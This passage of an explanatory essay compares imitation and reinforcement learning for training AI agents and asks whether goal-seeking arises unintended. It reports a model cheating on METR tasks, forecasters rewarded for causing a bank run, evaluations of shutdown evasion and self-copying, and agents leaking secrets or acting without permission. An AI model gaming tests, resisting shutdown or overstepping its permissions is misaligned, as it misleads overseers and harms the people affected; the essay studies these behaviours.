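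METR tested Sol on more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting attempts that involved cheating as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

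METR also tried leaving these attempts out. R&D World reports that this removed the data for several long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low, because Sol might have solved some tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. The estimate of 270 hours counts tasks Sol may not have been able to solve without one. METR's evaluation doesn't show how Sol learned to take shortcuts, though being rewarded for them during training is an obvious possibility. Closing the loopholes and repeating the test would give a better estimate, but Xiaomi needed several rounds of repairs before its own hacking agent stopped finding new loopholes.

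## Which training route gives the most useful agency for its cost?

Under the heading "available techniques", Carlsmith argues that it may be cheaper to train one general agent and adapt it to each task than to train a separate system for each, even if none of the tasks needs an agent. For example, a company that trained a classifier only to sort its mail would need thousands of labelled letters, and would have to start again for the next task.

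He thinks this is especially likely where training data are scarce, as they may be for most useful tasks. He compares the situation to making tables. If flammable wood is the only cheap material, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

Carlsmith suggested that developers might train a general agent by reinforcement learning alongside many other agents, or by something like evolution. In practice, developers got most of the generality from predicting text and added agency afterwards. The company with mail to sort could therefore fine-tune the predictor without adding agency. But if developers turn all their best models into agents, the company will probably buy an agent anyway. How often this happens depends partly on the cost of turning a predictor into an agent.

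### Why not start with reinforcement learning?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning avoids the cost of a teacher, but it wastes most of its attempts unless the model already succeeds fairly often.

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether an attempt succeeded provides an average of 1 bit of information when success and failure are equally likely, 0.72 bits when the chance of success is 20%, and only 0.011 bits when it is 0.1%, because the developer could have guessed that the attempt would fail. An attempt can involve 100,000 tokens, so the agent may do a lot of work for almost no information.

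Imitation gives the student a target for every token the teacher wrote. Suppose a recording contains 5,000 of these tokens, and the student typically gives each one a probability of 0.9. Each token then carries −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, for a total of about 760 bits. That total exaggerates the advantage of imitation, since many of the bits concern wording that doesn't affect whether the task succeeds. The one bit from a test suite records whether it succeeded, which is what the developer wants to know. But when successes are rare, even a recording full of irrelevant detail is much more informative than another failure.

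A low success rate is expensive when the training program compares attempts in groups of 16, as Xiaomi's does. Only about 1.6% of these groups contain a success when p is 0.1%, compared with 97% when p is 20%. At $1.50 per attempt, roughly what Xiaomi's larger model cost to run, a group costs $24. The developer would therefore pay about $1,500 for each group that contains a success at the lower rate, and about $25 at the higher one. *MiMo-V2.6* explains that Xiaomi filters out groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, but by then Xiaomi has already paid for them.

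A network with random weights would have almost no chance of repairing a bug. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would type any particular ten-token command once in 10^50 attempts on average. AlphaZero could start from random play because its moves were always legal and every game ended with a result it could learn from.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, explain how imitation avoids this search. They show that it changes the weights in the same direction, on average, as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward:

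r(x, y) = 1/π_θ(y | x) if y is the teacher's response to task x, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the student would produce the teacher's response once in a million attempts. Reinforcement learning would need about a million attempts to find that response, and would typically give it a reward of 1. Imitating the response has the same average effect as making those attempts and giving the successful one a reward of a million, but the developer doesn't have to run them.

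These huge implicit rewards can also distort the student's training, because training changes the student most where it gave the teacher's behaviour the lowest probability. Jiang and colleagues describe one remedy, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student gave that token.

### Recordings first, then practice

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, tried several of these routes on agents that repair software. Their starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, solved 22.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands scaffold. Two much larger models supplied 107,185 recordings of about 21,000 tokens each. After training on these recordings, the smaller model solved 62.1% in OpenHands and 64.3% in the simpler mini-swe-agent scaffold. Reinforcement learning on about 2,000 more tasks then raised the mini-swe-agent score to 67.5%.

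The table shows how the score in mini-swe-agent grew with the number of recordings. The smaller sets contain only successful attempts.

| Training | Bugs solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 512 recordings, chosen at random | 45.8 |
| 1,024 recordings, chosen at random | 50.3 |
| 2,048 recordings, chosen at random | 52.8 |
| About 12,000 recordings | 57.9 |
| About 32,000 recordings | 59.3 |
| All 107,185 recordings | 64.3 |
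| All recordings, then reinforcement learning | 67.5 |

The first few hundred recordings helped by far the most. The full set did better partly because it also included 32,536 failed attempts. Peng and colleagues had the teacher reread each failure and estimate, at each step, how likely the agent was to succeed. The student then learned only from the parts of these failures where the estimate was rising, such as when the agent found the right file. Adding these parts to 32,000 successful recordings raised the score from 59.3% to 61.2%.

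Peng and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning helps more after a little imitation or a lot. A model trained on 512 selected recordings improved by 2.0 points, from 48.1% to 50.1%, while the model trained on all the recordings improved by 3.2 points. On bugs in several other programming languages, the lightly trained model improved from 22.0% to 28.7%, but the heavily trained one fell slightly from 51.0%. The researchers think heavy imitation narrows a model's range of behaviour, and further training then narrows it more.

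Even after reinforcement learning, the lightly trained model did far worse on both tests than the heavily trained model had done without it. A developer who could get 100,000 more good recordings would therefore have gained much more from imitating them than from reinforcement learning.

The comparison doesn't hold cost constant, though. The reinforcement learning run generated about twice as many attempts as it used for updating the weights, and it used at most 19,200. The teachers, which were much larger models, had made more than 107,000 attempts. Imitation is therefore cheap mainly for developers who don't have to pay for the recordings. Peng and colleagues have released theirs, so other developers can use them for free.

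Reinforcement learning did more for a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, raising the share of bugs it solved from 61.4% to 69.1% without any new recordings. The model had almost certainly been through a lot of agentic training already, since it could solve 61% of these bugs at the start. It was therefore not a pure predictor, although Peng and colleagues call it the base model. The result shows that a developer can skip imitation if somebody else has already given the model equivalent training.

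To waste fewer attempts, they made 16 per task and selected eight, ideally including three to five successes. They estimate that renting 128 isolated computers for the agents would cost between $673 and $3,362 for ten days, a typical amount for such training. That is much less than Xiaomi's $2.6 million, but it excludes the processors that run and train the model.

### How small can a specialist be?

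In *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026), the agents started from random weights instead of a pretrained model, and most had between 5 and 50 million parameters. For each of three environments, a larger model attempted the tasks, and a small network learned to predict the larger model's responses in the successful attempts. The small network was then trained by reinforcement learning.

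In Crafter, a survival game with 22 possible achievements, the larger model averaged 12 per game. A network with 5 million parameters overtook it after 4 to 6 million steps of practice and finished with an average of 14.3. Another network of that size learned to do household tasks with incomplete instructions, so it had to ask questions such as where to put an object. It solved 74.4% of unseen tasks, while its teacher, a model with 26 billion parameters, solved 67.9%.

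Practice was less successful in an online shop. After practice, the small agent scored 50.0%, well below its teacher's 70%. A network of the same size that learned only by imitation, but from nearly twice as many recorded decisions, scored 56.8%. The researchers measured the two small networks' scores differently, so the gap between them may not be meaningful, but practice clearly wasn't much better than more recordings.

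Sorokin and colleagues also tried adding continued guidance from the teacher to the rewards. For the same amount of practice, this raised the shopping score to 67.2% and the Crafter score to 15.4. On the household tasks, it lowered the score in validation games from 93.3% to 83.3%, possibly because the guidance there covered the agent's commands as well as its questions, which kept it closer to what it had already learned. All the agents started with imitation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much practice imitation saved.

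A slightly larger network played Crafter from images. It averaged 8.96 achievements after imitation, 18.48 after 50 million decisions of practice, and 19.19 after a billion, so the last 950 million decisions added less than one achievement. *ZeroHero* lists a score of 16.90 for GPT-6 Astra, which played from text descriptions and under different test conditions. Even allowing for those differences, a tiny specialized network can evidently compete with a very expensive general agent at one game.

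This counts against Carlsmith's argument when a computer can simulate the task quickly and cheaply. A company that will do one such task millions of times may be better off with a specialist. But these specialists learned from recordings of general models playing the same games, so somebody had to train a general agent first. Most business tasks also lack a simulator that can run a billion decisions.

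### Does practice transfer better than imitation?

An agent is more useful if it can also handle tasks and software that differ from those in its training. Peng and colleagues trained two copies of a model on recordings of the same kind of tasks, one from the mini-swe-agent scaffold and the other from the OpenHands scaffold. Little of what each copy learned in one scaffold was useful in the other. The copy trained on mini-swe-agent recordings solved 57.9% of bugs in that scaffold but 19.0% in OpenHands, less than the 22.0% the original model solved there. The copy trained on OpenHands recordings solved 53.5% in OpenHands and 28.0% in mini-swe-agent.

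*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared imitation (supervised fine-tuning) with reinforcement learning on a card game and on navigation through city streets, including versions with changed rules or unfamiliar images. Models trained by reinforcement learning with outcome rewards could still do the changed tasks, while those trained only by imitation tended to memorise the original rules. Reinforcement learning also made the models better at recognising what was in the images. But they first needed some supervised fine-tuning to produce answers in a consistent format.

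One explanation is that a model that practises has to find a method that works for it, while one that imitates a teacher can reproduce its words without learning why they worked. But some of the difference may come from the data. Reinforcement learning with groups of attempts ignores tasks that the model always passes or always fails, while imitation trains on everything in the dataset. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the fine-tuning data to close the gap. It also cites evidence that small models can become better at reasoning by imitating a strong teacher than by practising.

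In *Orchard*, practice after heavy imitation improved performance on familiar bugs but not on other programming languages. So practice often transfers better than imitation, but developers can't rely on it. Training on varied recordings also helps transfer. The model that learned from all the recordings, which came from two scaffolds, solved 45.0% of bugs in a third scaffold it had never seen, compared with 3.6% for a competing model trained in only one scaffold.

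### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

A model that does better after reinforcement learning may have learned new methods, or it may just choose more reliably among methods it already had. Researchers call the latter elicitation. Yue and colleagues tried to tell them apart in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

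pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%, and reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the model's average score rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 500 attempts at each, the original model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. The original models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did add new ways of reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model limits what this kind of reinforcement learning can achieve.

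A model given many attempts can also succeed by luck, so a high score may overstate what it understands. If the answer to a question is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of getting it right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because Yue and colleagues also looked at how likely the original models were to write the trained models' reasoning.

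Researchers on ProRL, a project at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argue instead that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities if it continues for long enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that moves through a planned sequence of tasks.

Long tasks show how both sides could be right. Suppose a task requires 100 decisions in a row, and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in 10^30 attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter tasks raises its accuracy on each decision to 99%, it will complete the long task 37% of the time. The original model could have made each of those decisions, so in a sense the training only elicited what was there. But the trained model can finish work that the original could not have finished in any affordable number of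 attempts.

Yue and colleagues didn't test long agentic tasks, and the agent results above only partly settle the matter. The best *Orchard* agent solved 69.7% of bugs with one attempt and 82.4% at least once in six. If its failures had been random, six attempts would have solved 99.9%, so it can hardly ever fix some bugs. Peng and colleagues don't give the starting model's six-attempt score, which would show whether training enabled it to fix any new bugs.

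They also trained an agent for office tasks, which solved 59.6% of the ClawEval tasks at least once in three attempts. In the *OpenForge RL* experiments described earlier, the original model solved 39.8% in a similar scaffold. Training therefore did more than make the agent consistent on tasks the original model could already solve within three attempts. But the agent had also imitated a stronger model, which Yue and colleagues agree can add new abilities. A cleaner test would give an agent hundreds of attempts at each task before and after reinforcement learning alone. At $1.50 per attempt, 256 attempts at each of 500 tasks would cost $192,000 before training and the same again afterward.

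Training that only elicits abilities a model already has may be valuable enough for a buyer, because an agent can't send a customer 500 different replies and keep the one that worked. Where a program can check the results, a company could instead run a model without this training many times, but it would have to pay for all the failures on every task.

### When checking is easier than doing

Even if reinforcement learning mostly elicits existing abilities, it is not obvious why it should do this better than imitation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines a common two-step procedure, in which a developer trains a reward model on data such as people's preferences between answers, then uses its scores for reinforcement learning. This often gives better results than training directly on the data, which is puzzling because the reward model can't contain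 more information about those preferences than the data did, and the answers generated by the model being trained don't add any.

The explanation best supported by their tests is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by looking for repeated digits, but solving it takes a method. A simple checker is easy to learn from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that do well under some simple checker, instead of every policy that might fit the examples.

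The earlier calculation about imitation gives a rough estimate of how many fewer examples a learner needs to learn a checker than a policy. The number of examples grows with ln(20M), where M is the number of candidates the learner has to choose between. This is about 31 for a trillion candidate policies and about 10 for 1,000 candidate checkers, so learning the checker takes about a third as many examples.

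The puzzle is smaller for coding agents, because running the tests gives them information that the recordings didn't contain. But the explanation suggests another reason why reinforcement learning suits programming better than business strategy, where judging a plan may be almost as hard as making one.

### A teacher that grades every token

On-policy distillation combines practice with detailed feedback. The student attempts a task itself, and a stronger model reads the attempt and gives the probability that it would have written each token. Training then makes the student less likely to write tokens that the teacher considers improbable. In its usual form, it minimises the average of

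log π_θ(x_t | x_(<t)) − log π_teacher(x_t | x_(<t))

Here x_t is the token the student wrote and x_(<t) is everything before it. Suppose the student gives a command a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 3%. The difference in log probability is ln(0.6/0.03), or 3.0. If the teacher also gives it 60%, the difference is zero.

A few extreme disagreements can make this training unstable. Peng and colleagues got slightly better results by comparing the student with an equal mixture of the student and the teacher, which limits the penalty to at most ln 2, or about 0.69. In the example, the mixture gives the command a probability of 31.5%, and the penalty falls to 0.64.

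The teacher comments on the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to, as Ross did when he corrected his racing program. The student also gets useful feedback on failed attempts, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a rare success.

In *Orchard*, distillation from a teacher with 397 billion parameters raised the newer student's score from 61.4% to 66.1% without any test results. Outcome-based reinforcement learning reached 69.1%, and combining the two reached 69.3%. Peng and colleagues say at one point that distillation achieved the 69.3% without verifying outcomes, but their table lists that run as using both signals.

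They also say that the combination reduced the cost of making attempts, but not by how much. The combination didn't use their method of making 16 attempts and keeping eight, so it may have needed only half as many. But the teacher had to read every attempt, and it uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, compared with the student's 3 billion. Reading takes less computing time than writing because a model can process many tokens at once, but it still adds to the cost.

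The larger cost is the teacher, which somebody had to train, probably with a lot of reinforcement learning. The student's developer also needs access to the teacher's token probabilities, which companies that sell only finished text may not provide. The teacher also gives poor feedback on tasks it can't do. If it assigns a low probability to a clever solution, the student learns to avoid that solution.

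### Why developers combine the routes

The table summarises how the routes differ. The entries are typical, and good data or a careful developer can change most of them.

| Route | Data needed | Computing cost | Ceiling | Generalisation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting and scaffolding | A few examples | Almost none before use | Abilities the model already has | Broad but unreliable | Repeating steps or losing the goal |
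| Trajectory imitation | Hundreds to millions of recordings | Low, if the recordings exist | Close to the teacher | Weak in unfamiliar scaffolds, unless the recordings vary | Getting lost after a mistake |
| Reinforcement learning from random weights | Environments and a verifier | Prohibitive for most language tasks | High in principle | Usually narrow | No first success to learn from |
| Reinforcement learning on a capable model | Environments and a verifier | High | Can exceed the teacher; disputed for the original model | Often better than imitation | Reward hacking |
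| On-policy distillation | Tasks and a stronger model | Moderate, plus the teacher's training | Close to the teacher | Little direct evidence | Copying the teacher's mistakes |

Imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Imitation can raise a success rate from 0.1% to 20% with few resources, and reinforcement learning becomes practical at about that point. Reinforcement learning can then make the agent better than its teacher. Peng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter browser agent on about 400 recordings from a 235-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning, the agent did substantially better than that model.

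Developers can combine imitation and practice without finishing one before starting the other. Jiang and colleagues describe a method that switches to imitation when the model is doing badly and back to practice when it is doing well. In another method, the model starts from a partly completed solution. Suppose a task takes ten decisions and the model gets each one right half the time. It succeeds in about 0.1% of attempts from the beginning, but in 12.5% if an expert has already made the first seven decisions. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from 1.6% to 88%. Jiang and colleagues found that applied studies published between 2023 and 2025 increasingly combined the two kinds of training.

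The best mix of training methods depends on whether someone else has already built a better agent. If so, training on that agent's recordings or grades is probably the best value, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand tasks can then raise scores by the last few points. A developer that already has the best agent has no better one to copy, so it must pay for reinforcement learning on a large scale. It can then pass on what its agent has learned to smaller models, as Xiaomi has done with a 9-billion-parameter version of MiMo-V2.6.

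## Does agency arise when nobody trains for it?

In every route described so far, developers add agency on purpose. Carlsmith thinks planning might also appear as a by-product when developers train a system to do something else very well. If so, a developer who wants only a good predictor, and trains a network on text without the recordings and rewards, might still get a system with aims of its own.

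### The by-product argument

If planning is as widely useful as Carlsmith thinks, it probably helps with some tasks that don't seem to require an agent, such as predicting text. Training strengthens whatever internal computation lowers prediction error. With a capable enough network and enough training, that computation could include making and executing plans, and the designers might not be able to tell.

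Carlsmith cites a comparison with evolution, which he attributes to Yudkowsky. Natural selection favoured only reproduction, but it eventually produced humans, who plan explicitly. This is good evidence that a process without foresight can produce planners. It is weaker evidence about text prediction, because our ancestors' plans helped them reproduce by changing the world around them, while a network's output during pretraining can't change the text it has to predict.

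Several things would have to be true for pretraining to produce an agent:

- Planning reduces prediction error by more than simpler methods that need the same amount of computation.
- The network has room for it. Since a network does a fixed amount of computation per token, it would have to spread a long plan over many tokens.
- Training can find it through small adjustments to the weights, most of which must lower the error on their own.
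- The plans serve some aim beyond the prediction itself.

There is already some evidence for the first three conditions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which language models chose later words before writing the words that led up to them. For example, a model writing a couplet may settle on the rhyme before it starts the line. This is a modest kind of planning that concerns only the text.

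The last condition is the hardest to meet. A forecasting system that plans which data to examine still isn't choosing its forecast to influence anyone.

Carlsmith mentions two other kinds of surprise. A system might infer strategically important facts from data that looked harmless. For example, a network trained on a company's electricity bills might infer where its computers are. Several modules might also together behave like an agent, although nobody designed them to.

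### Representing, imitating and steering

People often conflate the claims that a predictor represents agents, that it imitates an agent when prompted, and that it steers, meaning that it selects its outputs to bring something about.

To show that a network represents an agent, researchers need to find information about the agent's beliefs or aims in the network's internal state. They usually do this with a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from that state. They should then alter the state and check that the output changes accordingly, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind on a network that had learned only to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network had developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions. Andreas's experiment with the invented encyclopedia showed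 the same for a representation of authors' beliefs.

Imitation is easier to demonstrate because it shows in behaviour. If a model argues for a tax as one character and against it as another, it can imitate both, and the prompt supplied each character's aim.

Researchers need different evidence to show steering. They have to vary an output's effects and see whether the model's choice of output depends on them. Suppose they ask the model to forecast whether a bank will fail, and tell it either that a newspaper will print the forecast or that the forecast will stay sealed. Different answers wouldn't prove much, since publication may change the bank's chances and an accurate forecaster would allow for that. But sometimes several different forecasts would each come true if published. If the model consistently chose the ones that ruined a particular company's rivals, accuracy couldn't explain the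 pattern.

Evidence that a predictor represents or imitates agents isn't evidence that it steers. A crime novelist can represent murderers and imitate one convincingly without planning a murder.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

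f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast of 30% produces a 24.6% chance of a bank run, so it is wrong. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each produce a chance exactly equal to the forecast. These three are equally accurate, but the bank's customers would much prefer 10%.

Suppose the developer scores each forecast by its squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The table shows the scores for forecasts about the bank.

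| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run very likely. This forecast is less accurate than a forecast of 10% or 90%, but it scores better because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. The score therefore rewards the AI for destroying a bank, because doing so makes the world more predictable.

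Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting its honest belief. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule, including the logarithmic one used in pretraining, can reward inaccurate forecasts once the forecasts affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) reach similar conclusions and propose rules that avoid the problem under certain assumptions. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, for yes-or-no questions, special rules can keep the highest-scoring forecast close to accurate if the forecaster's influence is limited. No rule can guarantee this when there are more than two possible outcomes.

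A little calculus shows where the reward for influence comes from. Let E(p, q) be the expected error of a forecast p when the chance of a run is q. Since q = f(p), a small change in the forecast changes the error by

dE/dp = ∂E/∂p + ∂E/∂q × f′(p)

The term ∂E/∂p is the effect of fitting the forecast to the world, and the rest is the effect of changing the world. At 90% the forecast is accurate, so ∂E/∂p is zero. But ∂E/∂q is −0.8 and f′(p) is 0.64, so their product is −0.51. Raising the forecast by one percentage point therefore lowers the expected error by about 0.005, and training that takes the forecast's effects into account will push the forecast up.

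Training on a fixed dataset doesn't reward a network for influencing outcomes. The archive already records whether each bank suffered a run, and the network's forecasts can't change that record, so training can improve the score only by making the forecasts fit what happened.

A developer can do much the same with live forecasts by treating each outcome as given when updating the network. Suppose the developer keeps retraining the newspaper's AI to match the chance of a run that resulted from its last forecast. If it starts at 50%, the next forecast is 47.6% and later ones approach 10%, whereas from a start of 70% they approach 90%. The AI can still help to cause a run, but the starting point determines which forecast it reaches, and training never favours a forecast because of its effects. Consequence-invariant training, a proposed remedy, relies on this difference.

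Developers can reintroduce the reward for influence without noticing. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had networks predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so zero was the best prediction for both. But if a network predicted more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other became less variable and so easier to predict next time. Networks trained in the ordinary way did not learn to exploit this. The researchers then trained several networks in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this outer loop, networks often learned to make the bad prediction that made their later task easier, although the error measure was the same as before.

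In a simulated news service, the same outer loop led recommenders to change their users' interests sooner and more. The researchers' remedy was to move the networks between separate copies of the environment, which worked in the number test but not in the news service.

A company would create a similar loop if it released five versions of a forecasting system and kept the one with the best record. Even if it trained each version on a fixed archive, this choice would reward any version whose forecasts had made the world easier to predict.

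### Does the training route change what models aim for?

The most direct test of the by-product argument would be to measure how much one model pursues goals after pretraining, after imitation, and after reinforcement learning. None of the experiments below includes a model that has only been pretrained, so they test the argument only indirectly.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has towards a goal it is given:

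goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

Suppose random choices produce a tower 12 centimetres high, and a model is capable of building one 18 centimetres high. If the model's tower reaches 15 centimetres, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A weak model can therefore score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities. The researchers estimated what each model was capable of by testing the parts of a task separately.

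In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Their measurements of the blocks were imprecise, but they could repeat them without limit. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it only had to report a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once.

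Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but when it also had to work out the arrangement, it did no better than models that were worse at building. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still fell short.

This is weak evidence against the idea that goal-directedness comes automatically with ability. But Everitt and colleagues compared finished products from different companies, which differ in size and many other ways besides training method. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. They also tested only goals stated in the prompt, and a model may take few measurements because it has learned to keep its answers short. Agents have become much more persistent since then,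 but developers trained them to be, so this isn't evidence that persistence arises without such training.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. They ran InstrumentalEval on copies of the model that its developers had saved at many points in that training and released. InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 tasks that Yufei He and colleagues built in 2025 to find out whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. These are goals that help with almost any other goal, such as gathering resources. The tasks include evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour, and another model judges whether each answer shows reasoning toward such goals.

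| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental (%) |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0 |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4 |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8 |

The overall fall in instrumental reasoning is fairly convincing. Between imitation and the end of training, the judge's verdict changed on 16 tasks, and 13 of these changed away from instrumental reasoning. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

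The early rise is less convincing as an effect of reinforcement learning, because most of it came from training on preferred answers before reinforcement learning began. Step 200 was also the highest of 13 intermediate measurements, so chance probably exaggerates the peak. At that step, a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers, hardly more than expected by chance, compared with 88% at the end.

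Every copy in the experiment got the same prompts, so harsher wording at one stage can't explain the changes, and differences in wording accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores. Size matters more than wording, since the larger model gave more instrumental answers at both stages. Anyone comparing a large model trained one way with a small one trained another way could easily mistake an effect of size for an effect of training.

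The researchers' 1,024-token limit on answers may be another problem. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, so the limit may have cut off more of the later models' conclusions before they reached the judge.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a program that checks answers in mathematics or coding gives a model little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. Researchers at Palisade, a group that studies how models respond to being shut down, suggested instead that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding might partly cause self-preserving behaviour, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). The OLMo results count against a simple version of this idea, but they concern what a model writes about a described situation, rather than what an agent does with tools. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could also have a different effect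 and favour agents that avoid interruptions, because an agent interrupted halfway usually gets no reward.

### What a model can learn from harmless recordings

Imitation can also produce behaviour that nobody trained for. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 transcripts of agents using tools. Each has an instruction followed by commands and results, like an attempt in reinforcement learning, but no written reasoning. In some steps the agent does something harmful. For example, an agent assigned to analyse students' work finds an unrelated program using a lot of the processor and lowers that program's priority without permission.

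Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these recordings, and then tested it in a scenario where an agent can leak confidential information. None of the recordings was about leaking. She also trained copies on other data:

| Training data | Runs in which the model leaked (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6 |
| An existing public tool-use dataset | 7.3 |
| Harmless recordings by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0 |
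| Harmless recordings by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 |
| Recordings with harmful actions | 24.9 |
| The same recordings with the harmful actions removed | 24.6 |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that asking Gemini for harmful behaviour had left traces throughout the recordings, perhaps in the names of the tools or the order of the steps, and that the student picked up a tendency from them. She calls this *phantom transfer*. It suggests that developers may not be able to make recordings safe by deleting the bad steps.

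More than half of the increase also appeared after training on recordings that Gemini had written as harmless from the start. So part of the effect comes from training on tool use, or on Gemini's style of tool use, and only about nine percentage points seem to depend on the request for harmful behaviour. Those points could instead come from gaps in the filtered recordings, where the agent sometimes skips ahead because a step is missing. Nobody has tested this.

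The study used one model, and each main test used a single prompt. The fine-tuned models never schemed or pretended to share their developers' aims in the other tests, so whatever they learned was narrow. The study also used imitation as a substitute for reinforcement learning, and Dixit says the results might not carry over. Llama 3.3 could already use tools, so the experiment did not turn a predictor into an agent. It does suggest that a model can learn a tendency from recordings even if no single step in them shows it.

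### Goals or role-play?

Models could produce all these results without having goals. In one InstrumentalEval prompt, the model is helping to run a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and has to describe its planned actions, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". In another, the model is in charge of a project that is running late, under a boss who cares only about results and may replace it. A model that answers with a devious plan may be following the prompt's instructions or continuing a familiar story. Alparslan and colleagues accept that a positive score doesn't show an internal goal.

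Researchers can test this reading. If the model is following instructions, it should stop being devious when the prompt no longer contains hints to be. If it is playing a character, giving it a different character should change its behavior. If it has a goal of its own, it should pursue that goal under many unrelated prompts and sometimes sacrifice part of its assigned task for it.

Researchers can also make a behaviour useless and see whether it stops. Arghal and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key first, as an agent with an instrumental goal would. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. Given two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked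 up the key 67% of the time. It probably picked up useless keys because keys usually matter in the games it has read about, although these attempts alone could suggest that it wanted keys.

Behaviour can also hide a goal. A model may fail to pursue a goal because it isn't able to, and a model with a bad goal may behave well in a test if good behaviour serves that goal. For this reason, Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model. Their probes recovered a rough map of the maze and several planned moves, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with both. To show that such a plan guides the model, researchers would need to alter the plan and see the actions change. They would also need to find the same goal influencing the model's actions under very different prompts to show that the goal belongs to the model and not to a character it is playing.

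An agent that is only playing a disloyal employee can still leak real secrets if it has access to real email, so the distinction makes no difference to the victim. The developer still needs to know which it is, because changing the prompt can fix role-play, but a model with a goal of its own would need retraining. Dixit's models leaked in one scenario and never schemed in the others, which looks more like a habit or a role than a general aim. Repeating her test with many different prompts would be an easy way to check.

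## Could a system built around a pure predictor compete?

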